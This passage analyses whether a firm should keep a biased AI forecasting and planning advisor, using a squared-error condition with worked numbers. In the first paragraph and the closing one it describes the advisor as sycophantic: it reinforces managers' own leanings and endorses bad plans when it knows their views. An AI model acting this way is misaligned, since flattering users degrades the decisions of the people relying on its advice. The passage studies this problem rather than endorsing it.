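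A biased advisor can still be worth keeping if it brings enough information. Suppose managers' own sales forecasts have no average bias and a typical error of s₀. With the advisor, their forecasts are too high by b on average and vary around that average by s₁. Judged by squared error, the advised forecasts are better as long as:

b² < s₀² − s₁²

If s₀ is 2,000 units, s₁ is 1,500 and b is 800, the typical error is 1,700 units with the advisor and 2,000 without it, so removing the advisor would make forecasts worse. If s₁ is 1,900 instead, the typical error with the advisor is about 2,060, and managers would do slightly better alone. Subtracting 800 from every forecast would correct the bias only if it were the same for everyone, but an agreeable advisor may push optimists' forecasts up and pessimists' forecasts down.

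The firm can also remove the advisor from one task and keep it for another. Ordinary AI advice slightly reduced errors on problems with a correct answer, which favors keeping the advisor for planning. The case for keeping it in reviews is weaker, because there the advisor depends more on the manager's account of what happened.

Removing the advisor entirely makes sense if it still endorses bad plans about as often as good ones when the firm hides managers' views from it, and if forecasts are no better after its advice than before. The firm would then lose mainly convenience. But some managers might switch to private accounts, and the firm would then get the same advice without transcripts. Any rules that managers wrote with the advisor's help would also remain, so the firm should check them against the original sales figures.
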